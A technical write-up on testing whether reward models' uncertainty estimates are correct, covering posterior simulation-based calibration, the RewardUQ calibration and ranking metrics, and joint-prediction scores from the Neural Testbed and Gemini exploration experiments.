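2. Treat $r^*$ as the truth and simulate a new answer for every pair, which gives a second dataset $D'$.
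3. Run the method on $D$ and $D'$ together, and take $M$ draws.
4. Compute the joint log-likelihood of all $2n$ comparisons under $r^*$ and under each draw, and record the rank of $r^*$.
5. Repeat with new draws $r^*$ from the first fit, and test whether the ranks are uniform.

The justification is the identity behind ordinary SBC, with $D$ added as a condition throughout:

$$p(r^* \mid D)\,p(D' \mid r^*)\,p(r \mid D, D') = p(D' \mid D)\,p(r^* \mid D, D')\,p(r \mid D, D')$$

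Swapping $r^*$ and $r$ leaves the right side unchanged, so the truth $r^*$ and a correct draw $r$ have the same distribution. The identity holds even if $D$ didn't come from the Bradley–Terry model. Säilynoja and colleagues count this as an advantage because the check remains valid when the model is misspecified. It also means that a correct computation passes the check even if the model describes the annotators badly.

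The method under test supplies the truths for the simulations, which helps with ensembles that have no explicit prior. However, an ensemble of eight can supply only eight truths, and simulations that share a truth are not independent. The tester can give each simulation its own truth by training an extra member on the real comparisons. With this extra member and the doubled dataset, one simulation of the LoRA ensemble takes about 23 GPU-hours instead of 11. If that takes too much computation, or if doubling the data changes the posterior too much, Säilynoja and colleagues suggest starting each simulation from a random subset of the real data. With half the real comparisons and an equal number of simulated ones, the refit uses as many comparisons as the original fit.

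Posterior SBC is less sensitive than ordinary SBC to a constant error of width. Suppose the comparisons determine the parameters well and the stated variance is $c$ times the correct one. In units of the correct variance given $D$, the truth varies around the first fit with variance $c$, and the best fit to the simulated comparisons varies around the truth with variance 1. The refit has its centre halfway between the two fits, so the truth varies around that centre with variance $(1+c)/4$. The refit's own draws vary around it with variance $c/2$. The width factor that the ranks reflect is therefore

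$$\frac{c/2}{(1+c)/4} = \frac{2c}{1+c}$$

A true factor of 0.5 looks like 0.67, and a factor of 0.25 looks like 0.4. With ten parameters and $c = 0.5$, the truth has a higher joint likelihood than a draw 27% of the time, compared with 14% in ordinary SBC. The tester therefore needs more simulations than in ordinary SBC to detect the fault.

Posterior SBC can expose an error that depends on the size of the dataset. In *RewardUQ*'s linear head, the prior precision implied by the fitted centre is $n\lambda$, which is 620 for 62,000 comparisons and 1,240 for twice as many. A prior shouldn't change when more comparisons arrive. In the earlier example, the comparisons add only about 30 to the precision of each weight, so the refit shrinks the weights to about half the average size of the true ones. This head could still pass ordinary SBC at a fixed $n$ if the tester used a precision of 620 both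 in the prior that generates the true weights and in the width formula.

### Two case studies

Säilynoja and colleagues first tried posterior SBC on a model of 50 groups with five observations each. The groups share an unknown overall mean $\mu_0$, an unknown spread $\tau$ of the group means, and an unknown spread $\sigma$ within groups. A program can sample the group means directly (the centred version) or sample standardised deviations and multiply them by $\tau$ (the non-centred version). Both versions define the same posterior, but depending on the data, one of them can have a narrow funnel shape that the sampler explores badly.

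Ordinary SBC with 500 simulations found nothing wrong with either version. Posterior SBC, again with 500 simulations, gave different results on two artificial datasets:

| Dataset | Centred version | Non-centred version |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1.96$, $\sigma = 0.06$ | Calibrated | Miscalibrated for $\mu_0$ and $\tau$ |
| $\tau = 0.06$, $\sigma = 1.96$ | Overestimates $\tau$ | At most a slight overestimate of $\tau$ |

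These datasets come from the edges of the prior, so the failures had little effect on the average over the whole prior. The sampler's standard warnings flagged the same difficulties, but they don't give the direction or size of the bias.

The researchers also ranked by the joint log-likelihood, but the miscalibration they report is in $\mu_0$ and $\tau$. This makes sense because the likelihood doesn't depend on either parameter once the group means are fixed. A reward model with a separate adjustment for each annotator would have similar parameters, and a tester would need to rank by them directly.

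The likelihood was more useful in the other study, which fitted a predator–prey model made of differential equations to the numbers of hare and lynx pelts that the Hudson's Bay Company collected from 1900 to 1920. Ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours to run 250 simulations. The joint log-likelihood of the true parameters ranked in the upper half too rarely, while no individual parameter showed a problem. Posterior SBC took ten seconds to fit the real data and then 2.5 hours to run 500 simulations, and the joint log-likelihood passed the check.

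The prior gave considerable probability to parameter combinations that produce unrealistic populations. Fits to those populations were slow and sometimes failed to converge, but the real data had already ruled such combinations out. Ordinary SBC correctly showed that the program fails on some data the prior allows, though this failure didn't matter to someone interested only in these pelts.

A third study used neural networks trained on simulated data to produce the posteriors directly. Ordinary SBC gave satisfactory results for two models of human decision-making. Posterior SBC, conditioned on real recordings of brain activity and choices, showed that one parameter in one of the models was badly miscalibrated. Good results on simulated data may therefore not carry over to real data when the posterior comes from a trained network.

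### Refitting on the simulated comparisons alone

Leaving the real comparisons out of the refit saves computation, but exact inference can then fail the check. The blog post *Simulation-based calibration* raised this idea and warned that one can't expect the usual coverage. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai and colleagues worked out an example of such a failure.

An unknown $\theta$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and one observation $y$ has variance 1 around $\theta$. The correct posterior has mean $y/2$ and variance 1/2. The tester draws $\theta^*$ from this posterior, simulates $y'$ around it, and computes the exact posterior given $y'$ alone, which has mean $y'/2$ and variance 1/2. The z-score of the truth is then

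$$z = \sqrt{2}\left(\theta^* - \frac{y'}{2}\right) \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\frac{y}{2\sqrt 2},\ \frac34\right)$$

In a valid check, it would have mean 0 and variance 1. If $y = 1$, about 66% of the true values fall in the upper half of the ranks. If $y = 0$, the ranks cluster in the middle, as they would if the posterior were too wide.

The refit pulls the estimate towards the prior mean a second time, so the refits average $y/4$ while the truths average $y/2$. Recalibrating with this result would make a correct posterior worse. For $y = 1$, it would move the posterior mean from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduce the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61.

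Posterior SBC avoids this by refitting on both observations. The new posterior has mean $(y+y')/3$ and variance 1/3. The difference between the true value and that mean averages 0 and has a variance of exactly 1/3 for every $y$.

The distortion disappears if the data overwhelm the prior or contain no information, and it is largest when the data and the prior have similar influence. A reward head with hundreds of weights is likely to have some directions where their influence is similar, so the shortcut isn't safe for such a head.

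### Real comparisons missing from every fit

Posterior SBC has a gap that matters for the main question, because it can pass a method that ignores all the real comparisons. Suppose a bug makes the program lose the real comparisons whenever it runs, while it reads the simulated ones correctly. The first fit then returns the prior $p(r)$, and the refit returns the correct posterior given the simulated comparisons alone, $p(r \mid D')$. The joint distribution of the truth, the simulated data and a draw is

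$$p(r^*)\,p(D' \mid r^*)\,p(r \mid D') = p(D')\,p(r^* \mid D')\,p(r \mid D')$$

Swapping $r^*$ and $r$ again leaves the right side unchanged. The real dataset $D$ is the same in every simulation, so a test quantity $f(r, D, D')$ is a function of $r$ and $D'$ only. The truth and the draws are therefore exchangeable for every test quantity, including the joint likelihood of the real comparisons, and the ranks are uniform.

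In the normal example, an observation of $y = 10$ should move the posterior mean to 5. A program that never uses $y$ leaves the mean at 0 but still passes the check.

The same proof covers any first fit, however wrong, as long as the refit updates it correctly with the simulated comparisons. A program can therefore pass the check even if it always drops the real comparisons in Japanese but reads the simulated ones, swaps winners and losers only in the real file, or uses the wrong prior variance in both fits.

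The fault has to be the same in both fits. *Posterior Simulation-Based Calibration*, a tutorial for the Python package Simuk, shows a case where it isn't. The tutorial fits a model to eight real observations but keeps only one of them in the refits, and the ranks are clearly not uniform.

Säilynoja and colleagues recognise that a consistent bias would go undetected, but consider it very unlikely that a biased method would stay consistent when given more data. This is plausible for the faults they study, because they assume the code is correct and look for algorithms that explore a posterior badly. There is little reason to expect the resulting errors to follow Bayes' rule from one fit to the next.

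Posterior SBC is less reassuring for errors in handling data. It might have caught the indexing bug that Modrák reported in *SBC doesn't guard against ignoring (some) data/parameters*. If simulated observations were added at the end of each group, the refit would use the last real observation, which the first fit had skipped. But a bug tied to the real file, such as a wrong path or a filter on a field that simulated records lack, creates no such inconsistency between the two fits.

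The likelihood check catches a posterior that has lost all the real comparisons, because it scores no better on them than the prior. If only the Japanese comparisons are missing, the tester can compute the same likelihood totals for that subset, though the model may have learned enough from the other comparisons to hide the omission. Neither check reliably reveals the wrong prior variance.

Simulation from the prior is therefore still necessary. Its true values come from outside the method, so a program with the wrong prior won't match the simulator. The tester can also write the simulated comparisons into a copy of the real file, with the same format and fields, and run the whole program on it. Ranking by the joint likelihood will then show whether the program loses those comparisons. If the tester instead passes them straight to the fitting routine, ordinary SBC will miss this bug too.

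Säilynoja and colleagues recommend ordinary SBC to people who develop software and models for many datasets, and posterior SBC to people who analyse a single dataset. A team that writes its own training code and then relies on a single reward model does both kinds of work, so it needs both checks.

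## Scoring uncertainty on held-out comparisons

Few developers of reward models test whether a stated posterior is correct. Developers usually set aside some comparisons before training and score the model's predictions on them. This method requires fitting the model only once and can use real annotators' answers. But nobody knows the true reward function behind those answers, so developers can score only the predicted choices, and some common scores hardly depend on the stated uncertainty.

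Zhou and Biyik compared their method with four others by the log-likelihood of held-out comparisons. On one simulated walking task they added two calibration measures, and their method came first on one and second on the other. All three measures score one prediction at a time, and Zhou and Biyik leave joint predictions to future work. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* instead uses the prediction error on the half of the test responses with the lowest stated uncertainty. On UltraFeedback, its method had a mean squared error of 0.38 on that half, while a model without uncertainty estimates had 1.48 on a random half. A low error suggests that the uncertainty separates easy responses from hard ones. But the score uses only the order of the uncertainties, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it.

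### Calibration error and the model that always says 0.5

The most common calibration measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predicted win probabilities into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the first response won:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\big|f_b - \bar p_b\big|$$

Here $N_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average, and $f_b$ is the share of those comparisons that the first response wins. If a tenth of the predictions fall in a bin where they average 0.8, and the first response wins 70% of those comparisons, the bin adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the error.

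Preference datasets usually list the winner first, which would make every outcome a win. *RewardUQ* therefore includes each comparison twice, once in each order, with the label reversed in the second copy. It computes the predictions from the mean rewards alone, so its ECE doesn't depend on the uncertainty $u$, and doubling every error bar leaves it unchanged.

To judge the error bars, *RewardUQ* adds an expected bound calibration error (EBCE). The tester sorts the lower bounds on the win probability into bins and counts only the cases where the average bound is above the share of wins:

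$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\max\big(\bar l_b - f_b,\ 0\big)$$

where $\bar l_b$ is the average lower bound in the bin. The same calculation for upper bounds gives the same number, because every comparison appears in both orders. Bounds that are far too loose add nothing to the error.

This makes a perfect result on both measures very easy to get, even for a model that is calibrated but useless, like the climatological forecaster in the first section. For example, a model that always predicts 0.5, with bounds of 0 and 1, has all its predictions in one bin. Exactly half the outcomes in that bin are wins, so the ECE is zero. The EBCE is also zero because the share of wins can't be below 0 or above 1.

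A model with no uncertainty can also have a low EBCE. Its bounds equal its predictions, and each overestimate in one bin has a matching underestimate in the mirror-image bin, so its EBCE is half its ECE. For example, an ordinary reward model with an ECE of 0.02 has an EBCE of 0.01.

### The ranking score

*RewardUQ* handles the uninformative case with a third measure. It calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let $w$ be the share of comparisons in which the model gives the winner the higher reward. Let $CT$ be the share in which it is confident and right, and $CF$ the share in which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

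$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{w + \alpha(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w) + \alpha w}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score compares how often the model is confident when right with how often it is confident when wrong, regardless of its accuracy. With $\alpha = 1$, the score is $CT - CF$. *RewardUQ* uses 0.2 as a compromise. The model that always predicts 0.5 is never confident, so it scores 0. This is the only one of the three results that gives it no credit.

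One weakness of the score is that it can be higher for a model that reports no uncertainty than for an equally accurate model with informative error bars. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always confident gets 0.95 − 0.56 = 0.40. A model with the same accuracy that is confident in 40% of its right predictions and only 10% of its wrong ones gets 0.33.

The score can also favour too much uncertainty, because it counts every disagreement with an annotator as the model's mistake. Suppose true margins have a variance of 1 and a model matches the true reward function exactly, so its uncertainty should be zero. Annotators still disagree with it in about a third of comparisons, and it scores 0.21. If the developer widens its error bars until it is confident only about margins above 0.5, the score rises to 0.28, because most of the disagreements are in close pairs and the score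 stops counting those as mistakes once the model is uncertain about them.

Treating the two intervals separately also ignores any correlation between the errors in the two rewards. When the errors are correlated, as in the earlier example of two similar responses, the intervals can overlap even though the margin has little uncertainty. A model can then assign a high probability to one response being better and still not count as confident.

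### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* compared the four methods from the section on draws: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers tuned each method's settings on UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01, then chose the remaining setting with the highest ranking score for each method. The final scores come from RewardBench, a benchmark with comparisons on chat, safety and reasoning. They also trained each method on two other datasets, of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

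Some of the base models were general language models from the Qwen 3 series, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The others were from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA ensemble and dropout take more compute, so the researchers tried them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

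The linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The linear head and the ensemble of heads can't change the embeddings they receive. When they started from plain Qwen 3, they did worse than the two methods that also train the language model, but both improved greatly when they started from a Skywork model. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that this work could have had better results with models already trained on preferences.

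Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their overconfidence. The ECE on RewardBench typically stayed below 0.10 and the EBCE below 0.04, although the EBCE of the ensemble of heads rose sharply with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

These results are useful for choosing a base model, but they give little evidence about whether any of the posteriors is correct. The linear head without the Hessian's weights scores best in most settings, yet its formulas imply two conflicting priors. It also has a smaller multiplier $\beta$ than the ensemble of heads and dropout, so more of its predictions count as confident. Some of the differences between methods may come from that choice. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how well the ranking score predicts success in training a language model.

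### Predicting several outcomes together

A different score does depend on epistemic uncertainty, and it involves a joint likelihood too. In SBC, the joint likelihood belongs to one reward function and covers the comparisons used for training. Here the tester computes the probability that the whole stated posterior gives to several held-out outcomes together, by averaging the joint likelihoods of its draws:

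$$\hat p(w_1, \dots, w_\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\ \prod_{i=1}^{\tau} \sigma(m_{k,i})$$

In this formula, $m_{k,i}$ is the margin that draw $k$ gives to the winner of held-out comparison $i$, and $\tau$ is the number of outcomes. The formula multiplies within each draw before averaging over the draws. Averaging first would give a product of single predictions, which would not show how the draws differ.

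Consider two models and one pair of responses, A and B. The first model is sure that the pair is a toss-up. The second thinks A's chance of winning is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. Both predict 0.5 for a single comparison, so no score on single predictions can separate them. Now suppose five people compare the pair and all prefer A. The first model gave this a probability of 0.5⁵ = 0.031, and the second gave it

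$$\tfrac12\big(0.9^5 + 0.1^5\big) = 0.295$$

The second model gives a run of wins for A a higher joint probability because it would learn from each answer. Its predicted probability that A wins the next comparison would rise from 0.5 to 0.82 after one win, 0.89 after two, and about 0.90 after three. The first model would still predict 0.5 after any number of wins. Each model's joint probability is the product of its successive predictions.

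The score doesn't simply reward uncertainty. If A wins three times and B twice, in a particular order, the first model gives that sequence a joint probability of 0.031 and the second gives it only 0.004. The logarithm of the joint probability averages −3.5 for the first model and −4.6 for the second when the pair is a toss-up, but −3.5 and −2.3 when A's true chance of winning is 0.9 or 0.1.

The idea of evaluating learning systems this way comes from a group at DeepMind. In *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), Wen, Osband and colleagues argued that good decisions often need accurate joint predictions. In one of their examples, a service recommends two of four films to a user who may be either of two types. One film delights the first type and bores the second, and another does the reverse, so the user has an average chance of 50% of liking each. The other two films appeal moderately to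 both types, and their average is 62%. Recommending those two leaves about a 13% chance that the user likes neither. Recommending the two divisive films almost guarantees that the user likes at least one, but finding this pair requires predicting the reactions to both films together.

### Experiments on joint predictions

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) then measured how much existing methods differ in *The Neural Testbed*. They generated a small random neural network to serve as the truth, used it to label points in two dimensions, and trained each method on between 1 and 1,000 of them. They repeated this for many such networks. The loss is the average log of a ratio, the true probability of some new labels divided by the probability the method gives them, so lower is better.

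| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods score almost the same in the first three columns, and the two with the best joint predictions have slightly worse ECE. A prior function is a fixed random network added to each ensemble member, which keeps the members' predictions different where there are few data. Dwaracherla and colleagues confirmed in their study of ensembles that prior functions improve joint predictions, and found that resampling the data helps further when the noise varies between inputs.

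Osband and colleagues also tested most of these methods on a decision task. For each choice, a program sampled one draw from the method and took whichever of 1,000 actions was best under that draw. Methods with a lower joint loss on ten labels lost less reward over 50,000 choices, while the loss on single labels had no significant relation to the reward lost. This is the strongest evidence that joint scores measure something developers should care about, at least when the uncertainty will guide data collection.

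The score needs care with high-dimensional inputs such as embeddings. Ten random inputs are then so weakly related that learning one label barely helps predict the next, and the joint probability is close to the product of the individual probabilities. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* with logistic regression, which is also the form of a linear Bradley–Terry head. With five or more input dimensions, constant guesses of 0.5 had less than twice the loss of the correct distribution, even when 10,000 labels were scored together.

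Their remedy, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and draws all ten test inputs from those two, with repeats. Repeating a single input would not be enough, because a method could treat all inputs as one coin of unknown bias and still get the best possible score. One surprising answer would then change that method's predictions for every other input. The seven methods they tested had scored about equally on single predictions, but with dyadic sampling their scores differed clearly on ten real datasets. Osband and colleagues call the approach a heuristic and accept that a method could do well on pairs of inputs and badly on larger sets.

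Real datasets have one label per input, so the experiments on real data counted that label again whenever an input was repeated. This is reasonable for images of digits, which almost everyone labels the same way, but with human preferences it can make a wrong model score higher than the correct one. If a pair is a true toss-up and the tester counts one recorded answer five times, the five outcomes always agree. The model that is wrongly split between 0.9 and 0.1 then scores 0.295 every time, and the correct one scores 0.031. Joint scoring of repeated pairs therefore needs several independent judgements of the same pair, which most preference datasets don't contain.

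Simulated annotators avoid this problem because they can answer the same question any number of times. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used one to apply the dyadic score to reward models. The annotator was a reward model built on Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences, with choices drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula. Two of its answers to the same question agreed about 62% of the time. The tested models were a single small head and an ensemble of ten such heads, each trained on 40,000 comparisons using embeddings from the much smaller Gemini Nano. The two had similar losses on single predictions, but the ensemble had a much lower joint loss. The researchers describe this as a sanity check that the ensemble's uncertainty is meaningful, and they also used the joint loss to choose learning rates.

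They then used the ensemble to choose which responses to compare. For each question, the program sampled two ensemble members and paired the responses that each scored highest. About 3,000 comparisons chosen this way matched the performance of 30,000 ordinary ones. A rule that picked the pair with the most uncertain outcome did well early but fell behind later, probably because it used comparisons on responses already known to be poor.

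In later work by the same group, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) relied on this kind of uncertainty at a larger scale. They updated a reward model and a 9-billion-parameter language model together as simulated answers arrived. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their system matched conventional training on 200,000. They measured success by how often the annotator preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's. This tests the whole system, including other changes to training, and the system could still choose good questions with a posterior of the wrong width.

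### Which faults each use detects

If the posterior is correct, ranking by the joint likelihood gives uniform ranks. With the held-out score, the tester doesn't know what value a correct posterior would get. Wen and colleagues define a version whose minimum is exactly zero, but computing it requires that unknown value. In practice, a held-out score can only show that one method predicts better than another.

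For the earlier cycle of preferences, which no reward function can reproduce, the Bradley–Terry posterior predicts about 0.5 for all three pairs, so its average log-likelihood on new comparisons is −0.69. SBC would never reveal this misfit, and the held-out score reveals it only when compared with the −0.64 from a model that allows cycles.

Errors of width show the opposite pattern. Take a linear head with 512 well-determined weights, 62,000 comparisons, the right centre and a quarter of the correct variance. SBC reveals this fault in a handful of simulations, but on held-out comparisons it is nearly invisible. In the notation of the Laplace head,

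$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\, d_i^\top H^{-1} d_i \approx 512$$

so for a typical pair, the variance of the margin times the weight $h_i$ is 512/62,000, or about 0.008. With an average weight of 0.2, the correct variance of a margin is only about 0.04. Reducing it to 0.01 hardly changes the probability of five answers about the same pair. By a second-order approximation, a tester would need about 70,000 groups of five answers for an 80% chance of telling the two posteriors apart at the 5% level.

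A larger group contains more information about the width. If the tester scored all the held-out comparisons as a single group, roughly 44,000 comparisons would be enough. But the average over draws would then depend almost entirely on the few draws that fit best, so the tester would need an enormous number of draws or an exact formula.

The joint score is much more sensitive when the posterior is still wide. In the toss-up example, about a dozen pairs with five answers each would distinguish the two models if the split model is right. The posterior is wide early in data collection, when a developer most needs to know which comparisons to buy.

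| | Ranking a simulated truth by joint likelihood | Joint score on held-out outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | A prior or another generator of true reward functions | Held-out answers, ideally several per pair |
| Fits | One per simulation | One |
| Result for a correct posterior | Uniform ranks | A good score, but nobody knows how good |
| All comparisons ignored | Detected in a few simulations | Predictions no better than 0.5 |
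| Too narrow where data are plentiful | Detected easily with many parameters | Almost invisible |
| Annotators who don't follow the model | Not detected | Visible if a better model is available |
| Comparisons lost from the real file | Detected only if simulated data take the same route | Visible if the loss harms predictions |

The tester learns little from either use about the optimised responses that a language model produces in training, unless the test includes such responses. The likelihood check on the real fit, which needs no held-out data, would also detect the loss of all the comparisons.

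A tester who simulates annotators can compute both. The Neural Testbed already draws a truth, generates training data and refits the method each time, which are the first steps of SBC. Ranking the truth by the joint likelihood of the training labels would require only one additional sum for each draw. The experiments with Gemini are less suitable in their current form, because all their answers come from one fixed reward model and SBC needs a new truth for every simulation.
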